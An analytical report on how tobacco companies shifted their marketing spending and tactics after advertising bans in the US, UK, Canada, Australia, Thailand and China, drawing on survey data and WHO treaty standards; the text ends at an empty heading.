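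The count probably missed some advertising, too. It didn't measure the size of signs, and it left out promotions and most advertising inside the shops. Some shopkeepers may have changed their displays because of the visit. When an observer returned to a shop that hadn't let the team take photographs, all the outside advertising was gone and the shop was described as fully compliant.

The 1998 settlement limited each outside sign at a shop to 14 square feet, but this didn't limit the total area of the signs. According to Newswise's *Tobacco companies find loophole in settlement stance on outdoor ads*, companies placed small advertisements close together so that they worked as one large one.

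Signs were a small part of the change in spending, though. Between 1998 and 2000, spending on shop materials rose by $56 million, about a sixth of the fall in outdoor and transit spending. Promotional allowances, which include payments for displaying and stocking cigarettes as well as volume rebates, rose by more than $1 billion. Some of that increase may have paid for better shelf positions, but the category is too broad to tell how much.

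### From advertising to discounts

Cigarette companies now spend most of their marketing budgets on price discounts. In 2022, the latest year with cigarette figures in CDC's summary of the data, discounts paid to retailers and wholesalers made up 85.9 percent of spending on cigarette advertising and promotion. That works out to about 79 cents per pack sold. Adding promotional allowances brings the share to 96.2 percent.

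Direct advertising fell from 78 percent of spending in 1975 to 3 percent in 2019. It shrank in absolute terms, from about $1.8 billion to about $0.2 billion in 2019 dollars, as well as relative to discounts. Levy and colleagues count shop signs, direct mail and websites as direct advertising, along with the older media.

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that successive restrictions pushed companies from television to billboards, then to shops, and finally to price discounts. Direct advertising fell to 61 percent of spending by 1986 and 21 percent by 1998. About three-quarters of the whole decline came before the settlement took effect, in a period when Congress closed no further advertising medium to cigarettes. Between 1988 and 1993, the companies nearly tripled their spending on coupons and retail offers, from $874 million to $2.56 billion, even though they could still advertise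 freely on billboards.

The apparent rise in discounts after the settlement also partly reflects a change in reporting categories. In Levy and colleagues' figures, price discounting rises from 9.4 percent of spending in 1998 to 75.6 percent in 2003. But the FTC has listed price discounts separately only since 2002, when they came to $7.9 billion. That same year, promotional allowances and retail offers fell by $6.3 billion. The companies had probably already been paying for many of these discounts and reporting them under the older categories.

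Adding discounts, promotional allowances, retail offers and coupons together avoids most of this problem. The total rose from about 22 cents a pack in 1998 to about 77 cents in 2003. So spending did increase substantially, but without the sudden switch that the separate categories suggest.

### Were the discounts a response to taxes?

The rival explanation is that companies used discounts to soften price and tax rises. The federal tax on a pack of cigarettes rose from 24 to 34 cents in January 2000 and to 39 cents in January 2002, and many states raised their own taxes. Companies also raised prices to cover the large annual payments they owed the states under the settlement. They would therefore have had a reason to offer more discounts even if the settlement had not banned billboards.

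A company can gain by raising its price and handing some of the money back, because it can choose who gets the discount. Suppose a tax adds 50 cents to a pack. The company can pass the full amount on to loyal smokers who will pay it, and offer 40 cents off in neighbourhoods where a higher price would make people quit. Levy and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, and cite research that found lower cigarette prices in poorer areas and areas with younger populations. A general price cut would keep the same poorer smokers but reduce revenue from everyone else.

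Store sales data fit both this explanation and redirection. *Point of purchase cigarette promotions before and after the Master Settlement Agreement* (Loomis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2006) used scanner records from a national sample of grocery stores from 1994 to 2003. It found that the share of cigarettes sold under a promotion rose sharply after the settlement and also during periods of sustained tax increases. Because the settlement and the tax increases came close together, a national trend can't separate their effects. Comparing states that raised their taxes soon after the settlement with states that didn't would help.

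Smokeless tobacco is a partial comparison. Its manufacturers made most of their shift away from direct advertising later than the cigarette companies did. Direct advertising fell from 62.5 percent of their spending in 1998 to 26.9 percent in 2002. The largest smokeless manufacturer signed a similar settlement in 1998, so this timing fits redirection better than the cigarette figures do. But Levy and colleagues find that smokeless discounts and promotions also tended to rise with prices, so the same two explanations remain possible.

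A large federal tax increase in 2009, of 62 cents a pack, is a better test of the tax explanation because it came long after the billboards had gone. If companies routinely used discounts to absorb taxes, they should have spent considerably more per pack that year. Instead, their spending on discounts, coupons and bonus cigarettes fell from about 51 cents a pack in 2008 to 49 cents in 2009 and 48 cents in 2010, before rising to 60 cents in 2012.

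Levy and colleagues suggest that discounts and promotional allowances may have reached a saturation point, since their combined share of spending hardly rose after 2002. But that share was already 93 percent, so it had little room to grow. The amount spent per pack did have room to grow, as its later rise shows, yet it didn't rise at first when the tax did. Perhaps the companies needed time to adjust their contracts with retailers, or were willing to let more of the tax reach smokers. Companies don't seem to match each tax rise with an immediate discount.

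Taxes and prices still seem a better explanation than the billboard ban for the size of the increase after 1998, mainly because the billboard money was so small. The two explanations can also work together. If losing an advertising channel makes smokers more sensitive to price, as Holak and Reddy found after 1971, a company facing a tax rise gains more from a discount than it would have with its old advertising. Price promotion would then be partly a consequence of the bans, even without a direct transfer of billboard money into coupons.

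Smokers don't see much of this spending. Levy and colleagues cite a study that found only 11.3 percent of cigarettes sold between 2011 and 2016 were price-discounted. Yet in 2013 the companies spent about 60 cents on discounts for every pack they sold. If all of that money had gone to 11.3 percent of the packs, the discount on each would have been about $5.30, most of the price of a pack. It seems more likely that much of the money went to retailers to lower ordinary shelf prices. A smoker who benefits from such a payment sees only the shelf price, and would have no reason to mention it in a survey about tobacco marketing.

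## What did smokers notice after the bans?

In 2002, 58 percent of British smokers said they had recently noticed tobacco advertising on billboards. By 2008, five years after the UK banned it, 9 percent said so. Smokers also noticed less tobacco advertising in shops, where it remained legal for almost two years after the billboard ban. But in Canada, smokers noticed many more special price offers while the government was ending tobacco sponsorship. These surveys give some evidence that companies redirected their marketing, but no sign that they replaced all the exposure they had lost.

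### A survey in four countries

These figures come from the International Tobacco Control (ITC) Four Country Survey interviews that Kasza and colleagues analysed. Interviewers telephoned the same smokers each year and recruited new ones to replace those who dropped out. The analysis covers the first seven rounds and 15 channels. It leaves out television, radio, films and mobile phones because so few smokers noticed tobacco marketing there.

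The four countries changed their laws at different times. The UK's main restrictions took effect in February 2003, between the first two rounds of interviews. Canada completed its sponsorship ban in October 2003 and banned most shop displays in 2008. Australia had banned tobacco advertising in most channels in the 1990s, and the United States introduced no major restrictions during the study. If awareness falls in one country just after a new law but not in the others, the law is a likely cause.

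Between 2002 and 2003, the odds that a British smoker had noticed a tobacco promotion by email rose by 62 percent. (The odds are the share who noticed divided by the share who didn't.) The general growth of email marketing explains this better than redirection by companies that had just lost their billboards, because the odds also rose by 68 percent in Canada, 60 percent in Australia and 41 percent in the United States. Only about 2 percent of British smokers noticed these emails in 2002.

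### The British ban

The survey reached 6,762 smokers in the four countries both before and after the British ban. Kasza and colleagues report that in this early comparison, awareness fell much more in the UK than elsewhere, and most in the channels the law had closed. Their own analysis follows the change to 2008.

| Share of smokers who noticed (percent) | UK, 2002 → 2008 | Canada, 2002 → 2008 | Australia, 2002 → 2008 | US, 2002 → 2008 |
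|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboards | 58 → 9 | 28 → 9 | 19 → 5 | 53 → 28 |
| Newspapers and magazines | 49 → 7 | 41 → 15 | 16 → 7 | 64 → 30 |
| Shop advertising* | 69 → 29 | 54 → 36 | 55 → 26 | 89 → 86 |
| Sports sponsorship | 57 → 17 | 51 → 10 | 34 → 15 | 35 → 16 |
| Special price offers | 62 → 25 | 25 → 19 | 34 → 15 | 86 → 71 |
| Direct mail* | 18 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 48 → 42 |
| Things that promote smoking, often or very often | 20 → 5 | 20 → 6 | 15 → 5 | 27 → 13 |
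| Average number of channels noticed* | 4.25 → 1.06 | 2.94 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 1.01 | 5.97 → 4.33 |

*The second figure is from 2007.

The average number of channels in which British smokers noticed tobacco marketing fell from more than four to about one. The American average fell by only about a quarter.

The timing within the UK also suggests that the law caused the change. Each odds ratio in the next table is the odds of noticing in one round divided by the odds in the round before, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the odds halved.

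| Channel in the UK | Legal change | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboards | Banned in February 2003 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Newspapers and magazines | Banned in February 2003 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Shop advertising | Restricted in December 2004 | 0.68 | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.62 |
| Sports sponsorship | Partly banned in 2003, fully in July 2005 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

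Smokers' awareness of billboard and print advertising fell most in the first year. Their awareness of sports sponsorship fell most in 2004–05, when the government completed the sponsorship ban, and that drop was much larger than in the other three countries.

Shops provide the best British test of redirection. Between February 2003 and December 2004, companies could no longer advertise on billboards or in print but could still advertise in shops. If they had moved their advertising there, we would expect more smokers to notice advertising in shops. Instead, the share who noticed it fell from 69 percent to about 60 percent in the first year, then hardly changed until the shop restrictions began.

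This differs from the United States in 1999, where Wakefield and colleagues found more tobacco signs and promotions in shops after billboards came down. One possible reason is that British companies knew the shop restrictions were coming, so new signs could have been used only briefly. Another is that the survey asked yes-or-no questions, which would not detect an increase in the number of signs seen by smokers who had already noticed some.

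### Did total exposure fall?

The average number of channels in which smokers noticed advertising fell sharply in Britain, but this number is a poor test of whether companies redirected their advertising. Suppose a smoker sees one advertisement a week in each of four channels. If a law closes three of them and the companies move all their advertisements to the fourth, the smoker still sees four a week, but the channel count falls from four to one.

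A better test is the survey's general question about how often smokers noticed things that promote smoking, because it doesn't depend on the channel. The share of British smokers answering "often" or "very often" fell from 20 percent to about 10 percent in the first year. The odds of giving one of those answers fell by 56 percent in Britain, compared with 37 percent in Australia, 32 percent in Canada and 18 percent in the United States. This is fairly strong evidence that the companies didn't fully replace the lost exposure, at least at first.

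The longer-term result is less clear, because awareness later fell in the other countries too. When Kasza and colleagues compared 2002 directly with 2008, the British fall on this question was not significantly larger than the fall in any other country. When they fitted a trend through all seven rounds, the British fall was significantly steeper than in Australia and the United States. Canada introduced new restrictions in these years, but Australia and the United States made few changes. Kasza and colleagues suggest that American awareness fell because companies spent less on marketing after 2003.

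Some of the decline may also come from interviewing the same people repeatedly. In 2003, Canadian and Australian smokers who had been interviewed before were less likely than new recruits to report noticing things that promote smoking. Perhaps they were bored with the questions or answered more carefully. British smokers didn't show this pattern, so repeated interviewing probably doesn't explain the large first-year fall in the UK.

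The survey is evidence that companies didn't fully replace the exposure they lost to the bans. They could still have redirected all the money to lower prices, payments to shops or new pack designs, and packs weren't among the survey's 15 channels.

Kasza and colleagues list British price offers as completely banned from 2003, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe them as "still permitted". A quarter of British smokers still noticed price offers in 2008, and the odds of noticing them rose by 24 percent in the last year. If the ban was complete, smokers may have been reporting illegal offers, or counting cheap brands and ordinary price labels as special offers. If companies could still make some offers, they might have caused the late rise by redirecting their marketing to them, but the rise came five years after the main ban, and American smokers also noticed more price offers that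 year.

### Price offers in Canada

The clearest sign of redirection in the survey comes from Canada. Canadian smokers' odds of noticing special price offers rose by 37 percent between 2002 and 2003 and by another 61 percent between 2003 and 2004, which implies that the share who noticed them rose from 25 percent to roughly 42 percent in two years. The share fell in each of the other three countries over the same period. Canadian smokers' odds of noticing shop advertising also rose by 29 percent between 2003 and 2004.

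Tobacco sponsorship was ending at the time, and smokers' odds of noticing sponsored sports events fell by 31 percent and then 21 percent. This would have left tobacco companies with money they could still spend on price offers and marketing in shops.

However, the first rise in price offers came before the sponsorship ban was complete, since the 2003 interviews ended in September and the ban took full effect in October. Companies knew the date and could have moved early. But a price war or a reaction to higher taxes could also have produced the rise, and the survey has no spending data to separate these explanations. The increase had also reversed by 2008, when only 19 percent of Canadian smokers noticed special price offers, fewer than in 2002.

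Even at the peak, there is no sign that price offers made up for the lost exposure. The share of Canadians who often noticed things that promote smoking fell in both years, with odds ratios of 0.68 and 0.65. Price offers may still have done more to keep people smoking than the sponsorship they replaced, but awareness figures don't measure this.

After Canada banned most tobacco displays in shops in 2008, the odds that smokers there noticed price offers fell by 44 percent, while the odds rose in the UK and the United States. Canadian smokers may have been noticing the offers on or beside the displays. If so, displays and price offers were complements, and banning the displays also weakened the offers.

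The odds of noticing shop advertising fell by 65 percent in Canada that year, but they also fell by 50 percent in the United States, which had no new law. Something other than the law, such as a change in the questionnaire, may explain much of the Canadian fall. The American fall in odds means that the share of smokers there who noticed shop advertising dropped from 86 percent in 2007 to about three-quarters in 2008.

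### Richer and poorer smokers

Companies could also respond to a ban by concentrating on poorer neighbourhoods. Awareness would then fall less among poorer smokers, even if the national average fell sharply. Kasza and colleagues compared smokers by income and education and found little sign of this. Immediately after the British ban, awareness of billboards and arts sponsorship fell more among the better-off, but other changes in awareness were similar across groups.

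In all four countries, the number of channels smokers noticed fell more among those who were better off. These smokers had noticed more channels at the start, and by the end the groups did not differ significantly.

### How reliable are smokers' memories?

In 2002, 53 percent of American smokers said they had noticed tobacco advertising on billboards in the previous six months, although the major companies had taken down their billboard ads by April 1999. Some may have been thinking of shopfront signs, and others of billboards they had seen years before.

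*Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China compared to Thailand* (Li, Yong and colleagues, 2009) explains that smokers can report an advertisement only if it was present, they paid attention to it, and they remember it when asked. Memories of advertisements also aren't "time stamped", so people have to guess whether they saw one within the last six months.

In 2008, 23 percent of American smokers still noticed clothing or other items with a cigarette brand, ten years after the major companies agreed to stop distributing them. People keep these items, so the exposure is real but isn't evidence of new spending.

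Li and colleagues suspect that people overreport advertising where it is rare, because it stands out, and underreport it where it is common. If so, the British ban reduced exposure by more than the survey suggests. But the survey could also overstate the reduction, because smokers who have heard about a ban may assume that they haven't seen any advertising. News coverage of the British law would have encouraged that assumption.

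The analysis covers only current adult smokers, so it can't show whether companies redirected their marketing towards teenagers or former smokers. It also doesn't measure how well each country enforced its laws.

### China's partial ban

Enforcement seems to have mattered a great deal in China. By 2006 China had banned direct tobacco advertising on television and radio and in newspapers and magazines, but had no clear restrictions on outdoor or internet advertising and few on sponsorship. Li and colleagues compared 4,763 smokers in six Chinese cities with smokers in Thailand, Australia and the United States, using surveys from 2005 and 2006. Thailand had banned most tobacco marketing in 1992.

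| Share of smokers who noticed (percent) | China | Thailand | Australia | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tobacco marketing | 73.4 | 22.4 | 60.3 | 95.3 |
| Shop advertising | 29.2 | 3.6 | 33.0 | 84.9 |
| Special price offers | 12.9 | 2.5 | 23.0 | 71.4 |
| Sports sponsorship | 26.0 | 3.5 | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Average number of channels noticed | 2.38 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 3.92 |

In China, 34.5 percent of smokers noticed tobacco advertising on television and 33.4 percent noticed it on billboards. If companies had obeyed the television ban and moved their advertising outdoors, we would expect smokers to notice billboards much more than television. Some smokers may have misremembered, but weak enforcement is also a likely reason, and Li and colleagues call for better enforcement of the existing law. Companies have less need to redirect their advertising if they can keep using a banned channel.

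Thai smokers noticed far less marketing than Australian smokers did, especially in shops. Li and colleagues attribute this to a broad and well-enforced ban, although they cite reports that shop advertising and indirect marketing had increased in Thailand since 1997. Firms may therefore have redirected some marketing there too, but if so, few smokers noticed it.

The comparison covers each country at only one point in time, so it can't show whether marketing moved to other channels after a ban. The Chinese sample was entirely urban, and interviewers met Chinese and Thai smokers in person but telephoned the Australians and Americans. These differences in method are unlikely to fully explain gaps as large as those between Thailand and the United States, but they might explain the small gap between China and Australia in shop advertising.

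The Chinese survey also included 1,259 non-smokers. About 25 percent of them had noticed things that encourage smoking, compared with 40 percent of smokers. Li and colleagues think non-smokers are less interested in tobacco marketing, so figures for smokers shouldn't be applied to everyone.

ITC surveys in eight European countries in 2016 also found that smokers noticed more tobacco advertising where the law was weaker. According to *Extent and correlates of self-reported exposure to tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship*, Germany was the only EU country that still allowed outdoor tobacco advertising, and German smokers noticed billboards much more than smokers elsewhere did. This shows that companies used the channel Germany had left open, but they may have used it just as heavily before other channels closed.

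### Vaping and social media

Newer surveys cover e-cigarettes, which many countries regulate less strictly than tobacco. In the 2016 round of the Four Country Survey, 49 percent of smokers and vapers in England had noticed vaping advertisements at the point of sale. Fewer than 19 percent had noticed cigarette advertisements there, four years after England's large shops had to start hiding their tobacco displays. Some of the vaping advertising may be redirection by tobacco companies that also sell e-cigarettes, but other companies were selling this new product too.

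*Trends in smoking and vaping among young people* (Hammond, Reid and colleagues, 2026) reports online surveys of 16- to 19-year-olds from 2017 to 2024. The share who often noticed vaping promotion peaked in 2019, at 32 percent in the United States and 25 percent in Canada, and fell to 16 and 11 percent by 2024. In England it was just over 20 percent in both 2017 and 2024, yet the share of young people who had vaped in the last 30 days tripled over that period, from 9 to 27 percent. Vaping among young people can evidently grow quickly without a lasting rise in how often they notice promotion.

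There is some evidence that restrictions on vaping advertisements reduce exposure. *A systematic review for the impacts of global approaches to regulating electronic nicotine products* describes a study of Canadian teenagers from 2017 to 2019, in which the share who often noticed promotion rose much less in provinces with stricter rules. It also describes a study in which the share of Polish shops with e-cigarette advertising fell from 92 percent in 2014 to 30 percent in 2019, after a ban in 2016. The Polish result doesn't rely on memory, but it can't show whether the advertising moved online.

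Such a move would be easiest to miss on social media. *E-cigarette marketing in the UK* (2021) found small increases in young people noticing vaping promotion in channels the law allowed, which could indicate modest redirection. It also found that many noticed vaping promotion on social media, where the law prohibited it. In 2024, Hammond and colleagues found that 39 percent of young people in England had noticed vaping advertisements on websites or social media, compared with 54 percent inside shops.

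Pettigrew, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to e-cigarette advertising and young people’s use of e-cigarettes*, surveyed 4,107 people aged 15 to 30 in Australia, China, India and the UK. The George Institute's *Most young people exposed to vaping ads, despite restrictions* reports that 31 percent of respondents had seen vaping advertisements on TikTok and Instagram, and 22 percent on YouTube. A survey can't show how many of these were paid advertisements, because respondents often can't tell whether a company paid for a post.

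## Which tobacco bans proved comprehensive, and how were the gaps closed?

The UK banned most tobacco advertising in February 2003, but small shops could still display cigarettes until 2015, and companies could sell them in branded packs until 2017. Australia and Thailand also passed broad bans and then spent decades extending them. All three governments closed most of the gaps, usually after companies had been using them for years, but each ban still has some gaps.

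### The treaty standard

The international standard is Article 13 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that came into force in 2005. It requires countries to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship. A country whose constitution doesn't allow a full ban must restrict them as far as it can. Article 1 defines advertising and promotion as any commercial "communication, recommendation or action" whose aim, effect or likely effect is to promote tobacco products or their use, even indirectly. It defines sponsorship as any contribution to an event, activity or person with the same aim or effect.

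A list of banned media, by contrast, covers only the media it names. Suppose a law from 1990 bans cigarette advertising on television, radio and billboards and in newspapers. Ten years later, a company could lawfully send text messages to smokers or pay shopkeepers to recommend its brand. Under the treaty's definition, the text message is a commercial communication and the payment is a commercial action, so both count as promotion even if the law doesn't mention them. For this reason, WHO advises governments to avoid lists that are meant to be complete, and to introduce any examples with words such as "including but not limited to".

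Under a broad definition, people can't always tell in advance what counts as promotion. WHO reads the definition very widely, treating vending machines as advertising "by their very presence" and all online tobacco sales as promotional. By that reasoning an ordinary tobacco shop might count too, but WHO would still let shops list their products and prices in plain text.

### Three tests of a comprehensive ban

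A government can call its ban comprehensive even if companies have plenty of room to move. Three tests help to check the claim:

- **Legal coverage:** does the law forbid indirect promotion, such as sponsorship and branded clothing, as well as ordinary advertisements?
- **Awareness:** how little tobacco marketing do people still notice?
- **The next move:** when companies tried something new, did the law already cover it, or did the government need new legislation?

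A ban can pass one test and fail another. A law that covered every medium in use in 1990 would have had excellent legal coverage that year but would have missed later advertising on the internet. Smokers' awareness of advertising partly reflects enforcement, which the text of a law can't show, but it doesn't capture payments from manufacturers to shopkeepers, because smokers don't notice them. The companies' next move is the most relevant test for redirection, but it is also the hardest to apply in advance because nobody knows what they will try.

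### The UK, Australia and Thailand

| | UK | Australia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advertising bans | 2003 | 1976 (broadcast) to 1995 (outdoor) | 1992 |
| Ban on shop displays | 2012–15 | State by state | 2005 |
| Plain packaging | 2016–17 | 2012 | 2019 |
| Vape advertising | Partly lawful; full ban planned for June 2027 | Banned unless authorised | Unrestricted, but sales are illegal |

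UK law now covers tobacco promotion well. In Tobacco Control Laws' database of national laws, *Regulated Forms of Advertising, Promotion and Sponsorship* reports that the UK bans tobacco advertising in all domestic media, as well as free samples, coupons, gifts and brand sharing. Several of these bans apply if the "purpose or effect" is to promote tobacco, which is close to the treaty's wording. The main remaining gaps are payments to retailers, face-to-face selling and sponsorship in a company's own name. Specialist tobacconists can also advertise tobacco products other than cigarettes and rolling tobacco inside their shops.

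British smokers also noticed much less tobacco marketing after the ban. But the UK did poorly at dealing with what companies did next. Although its 2002 law referred to the effect of an advertisement, the government dealt with displays and packs through separate legislation from 2009 onwards, and it needed another act in 2026 to cover vapes and nicotine pouches properly. A broad definition is of limited use if the authorities don't apply it to what companies are doing.

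Thailand used its definition of advertising more aggressively. In 2005 the health ministry decided that cigarette displays were advertising under the 1992 act, so it could order shops to hide them without a new law. Plain packaging did require new rules, which applied to all cigarettes on sale from December 2019. Tobacco Control Laws now describes the Thai ban on advertising and promotion as comprehensive, with limited exceptions, such as unpaid depictions of smoking. Companies can still sponsor events, but Thailand prohibits some publicity for the sponsorship.

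Thai smokers also noticed far less tobacco marketing than Australian smokers did in the 2005–06 surveys. Australian shops could still display cigarettes at the time, which may explain part of the difference.

Australia banned tobacco promotion one form at a time, so tobacco brands stayed on television for years after the commercials had gone. Grace (2019), in *11.3 Commonwealth (national) legislation*, dates the ban on television and radio advertising to 1976. But tobacco companies sponsored all the main football codes, the Australian Opens in tennis and golf, motor racing, and major opera and ballet companies. According to Tobacco in Australia's *11.0 Background*, television viewers across the country could clearly read the signs at these events.

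The obvious objection to ending sponsorship was that sport and the arts would lose their funding. Health promotion foundations in several states weakened this objection by showing that other sponsors were not so hard to find. Parliament passed a broader ban in December 1992, and most tobacco sponsorship ended by December 1995. Cricket kept its sponsor until April 1996. The government could exempt events of international importance that Australia would otherwise lose, which gave motor racing several more years of tobacco sponsorship.

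The national law left some point-of-sale advertising to the states. They can set stricter rules than the national ones, and all of them have restricted tobacco promotion to some degree (Grace, 2019, *11.4 State and territory legislation*). So for many years, how a company could promote tobacco in a shop depended on the state.

### The pack as an advertisement

The pack becomes more important to tobacco companies once they can't advertise elsewhere. In late 2004 Imperial Tobacco sold its British brand Lambert & Butler in special 25th-anniversary packs, and the brand's market share rose slightly. Geoff Good, Imperial's global brand director, said in 2006 that the company knew the pack was responsible. Britain had become a "dark market", the industry's term for a country with an advertising ban, and Imperial had changed nothing else in its marketing.

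This is unusually direct testimony that a company could still persuade people after the ban. However, the company was describing its own success, and rivals could have changed their prices or packs in the same months. The testimony also concerns one brand's market share, so it doesn't show that the packs increased smoking.

Plain packaging is the usual way to close this gap. WHO recommends that governments allow only two contrasting colours, a standard typeface, and a standard size and shape, with no logos. The brand name stays, along with health warnings and tax stamps. In the last months before Australia introduced plain packs in 2012, Imperial sold Peter Stuyvesant cigarettes there in packs that showed the old design being torn away to reveal a drab one underneath, with a slogan to the effect that what mattered was on the inside. After the change, companies put more colour words into product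 names, since the name was one of the few things they could still choose.

*Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), from WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO), reports that 25 countries have adopted plain packaging. Far more countries have therefore banned tobacco billboards than branded packs.

### Shop displays

A wall of branded packs behind the counter partly serves as an advertisement to every customer in the queue. WHO argues that these displays prompt impulse purchases, make smoking seem normal and make it harder to quit.

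Displays are also one of the most common gaps in Europe. WHO's *Enforce bans on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship* (2026) covers the 53 countries of its European Region, which includes central Asia. In 2024, 48 of these countries banned tobacco billboards and 35 banned advertising at the point of sale, but only 19 banned displays. WHO says that advertising bans have made the industry more reliant on displays. This is plausible, but WHO's evidence is a count of laws, not spending figures. Displays could also become more important to a company because it had lost its other advertising, even if it did nothing new in shops.

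Display bans have exceptions too. In the UK, specialist tobacconists can show their products if people outside can't see them. Bulk tobacconists can show theirs if they keep them in a separate area that customers don't have to walk through.

### Branded clothes and racing cars

Tobacco companies were planning for advertising bans long before most governments passed them. In a 1979 document, British American Tobacco advised its companies to find other products and services that could carry their brand names, so they could still publicise cigarettes once direct advertising was impossible. It acknowledged that this would be slow and expensive.

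Philip Morris did something similar with Marlboro Classics, a line of western-style clothing made under licence. A shop window could display the Marlboro name and remind shoppers of the cowboy from the cigarette advertisements without showing a cigarette. WHO calls this "brand stretching", and 31 of the 53 countries in its European Region ban it. Only 21 ban the reverse, where a non-tobacco brand is used on tobacco products.

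Alibi marketing can be harder to prove because it omits the brand name. Philip Morris sponsored the Ferrari Formula One team, and after tobacco logos became illegal at many races, Ferrari's red cars carried a barcode design where the Marlboro logo had been. Critics argued that the design looked like the logo at speed. Ferrari denied that the barcode was tobacco advertising but removed it in May 2010.

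A law against showing the word "Marlboro" would not have covered the barcode. The treaty's definition could, because it covers designs that are likely to promote the brand. WHO says that parts of words, designs and colours can have a promotional effect. A regulator would still need evidence that viewers connected the barcode with Marlboro. The barcode probably worked best on people who already knew about the sponsorship, so it could remind them of a famous brand but would have been a poor way to introduce a new one.

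### Campaigns without a product

In October 2018 Ferrari's cars began carrying the name of Mission Winnow, a Philip Morris campaign about science and innovation. The campaign mentioned no cigarette brand, and no product was called Mission Winnow. Ferrari dropped the name for the 2019 Australian Grand Prix after Australian authorities began looking into it.

WHO would ban this kind of corporate promotion, along with tobacco companies' charitable donations and even their campaigns against youth smoking. It reasons that improving a company's reputation indirectly promotes its products. British law is narrower and allows a company to use its own name in sponsorship if there is no link to a tobacco brand.

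A campaign like Mission Winnow seems unlikely to persuade many spectators to buy a particular cigarette, but selling cigarettes may not be its main purpose. In Australia, sponsorship had also allowed tobacco executives to meet politicians informally at sporting and cultural events. A company might therefore value a corporate campaign because it helps to prevent further restrictions, a benefit that a survey of smokers would not detect.

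### Payments to shops

Companies can also pay retailers to do the persuading. Génération Sans Tabac's *Australia* describes a University of Sydney study based on interviews with people who had worked in sales or marketing for tobacco companies. Companies gave shops financial incentives in return for promoting certain brands to customers or giving those brands more space. According to HRCareer's *Tobacco ads go behind counter*, the incentives included cash, rebates, all-expenses-paid holidays, exclusive parties and tickets to international sporting events. Companies also trained shop staff as brand ambassadors. In a separate survey of Australian tobacco retailers, a third said they had done something for a tobacco company in return for a benefit.

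Former employees know how these schemes worked, but a small group of interviewees can't show how common each practice was. The retailer survey suggests that the payments were fairly widespread.

The industry says that such payments only move smokers between brands. Medical Xpress' *Covert tobacco industry tactics exposed* (2020) quotes one of the researchers, Ms Watts, who rejects this because companies rewarded shops for reaching sales targets and pushing products to customers. That doesn't quite settle the matter, because a shop can meet one company's target by persuading customers to switch from a rival, without selling more cigarettes overall. But a shopkeeper who recommends a brand to someone trying to quit may well sell a pack that nobody would otherwise have bought.

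Australian law prohibited incentives to consumers but did not explicitly cover incentives to retailers. The UK still permits retailer incentives because its advertising ban exempts communications within the tobacco trade. Some exemption is hard to avoid, since manufacturers have to tell shops what they sell and at what price. WHO accepts this but would limit the information to people who make trading decisions. It also counts rewards for sales volume as promotion.

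### Vapes, pouches and heated tobacco

A company can also keep advertising in the same places but promote a different product. In the UK, vapes and nicotine pouches have had much looser advertising rules than cigarettes. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Ending the advertising and sponsorship of vaping and nicotine products* (2026), regulations from 2016 ban advertising for nicotine vapes on television and radio, in newspapers and magazines, and in most places online. Companies can still advertise vapes on billboards, in shop windows and on public transport. Nicotine pouches, which people place under the lip, have no advertising restrictions. *The Tobacco and Vapes Act has passed but what happens next* (2026), from the British anti-smoking charity ASH, notes that recent train passengers may have seen adverts for some of these products.

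The share of 11- to 17-year-olds aware of vape promotion in shops rose from 37 percent in 2022 to about 55 percent in 2025. This rise isn't clear evidence that firms redirected their promotion into shops, although the government presents its new ban as a lesson from partial tobacco bans. The rise started at least six years after the 2016 restrictions. Vaping had also become much more popular among young people, and more shops selling more vapes would have raised awareness even without redirection.

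The Tobacco and Vapes Act became law on 29 April 2026. The government plans to bring the Act's advertising and sponsorship ban into force on 1 June 2027. The ban will cover all vapes and nicotine products, as well as herbal smoking products and cigarette papers. It will be an offence to publish, design, print or distribute an advertisement in the course of business if its effect is to promote one of these products. The ban will also cover sponsored posts on social media.

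Companies are spending more on advertising before the ban begins. Business Quarter's *Nicotine advertising expenditure rises ahead of ban* (2026) reports a forecast that British nicotine advertising spending will reach £8 million in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure, after annual falls since 2023. Japan Tobacco International has a ten-year sponsorship deal involving London's O2 Arena, and Philip Morris International has sponsored entertainment and sporting events. Companies may want people to know their brands before advertising becomes illegal. But they are also competing harder for customers in a growing market, which could have raised spending without any ban. A few large campaigns could also explain an increase of about £4 million.

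Since 29 October 2026, the UK has also restricted free samples, large discounts and vending machine sales for these products. The government is consulting separately on their packaging and on how shops display them. If it acts soon after June 2027, it will have closed these gaps much faster than it did for cigarettes.

Another weakness was the 2002 act's definition of a tobacco product as one that people smoke, sniff, suck or chew. Companies could argue that this excluded devices that heat tobacco without burning it, and British supermarkets displayed advertisements for them. Since April 2026 the definition has included tobacco that people consume "in any other way".

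Australia has gone further on vapes. According to its Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2025), the law prohibits all vape advertising without specific authorisation, including on labels and to wholesalers. The ban therefore covers some of the trade advertising that the UK exempts for tobacco. Thailand, by contrast, bans the manufacture, import and sale of vapes but does not restrict advertising them. The sales ban removes most of the lawful reason to advertise, but officials have no advertising offence to use against someone who promotes smuggled vapes online.

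### How many countries have a comprehensive ban?

According to WHO's 2025 report on the tobacco epidemic, 68 countries have advertising bans at its best-practice level. These are about a third of the world's countries but have only a little over a quarter of its people. In WHO's European Region, 13 of 53 countries had comprehensive bans in 2024. Another 37 had joined WHO's tobacco control treaty but missed its five-year deadline for adopting one.

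WHO counts 68 countries as having comprehensive bans, but its standard is less demanding than the treaty's definition. WHO has to check laws against a list of forms of promotion to compare nearly 200 countries, even though it tells governments not to rely on such lists. Only 10 European countries ban the appearance of tobacco products on television and in films, so at least three of the 13 European bans counted as comprehensive must omit it. WHO also reports displays separately from its main lists of direct and indirect advertising. Companies in the 68 countries may therefore still have room to promote tobacco, even though the laws are broad.

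### Advertising from abroad and online

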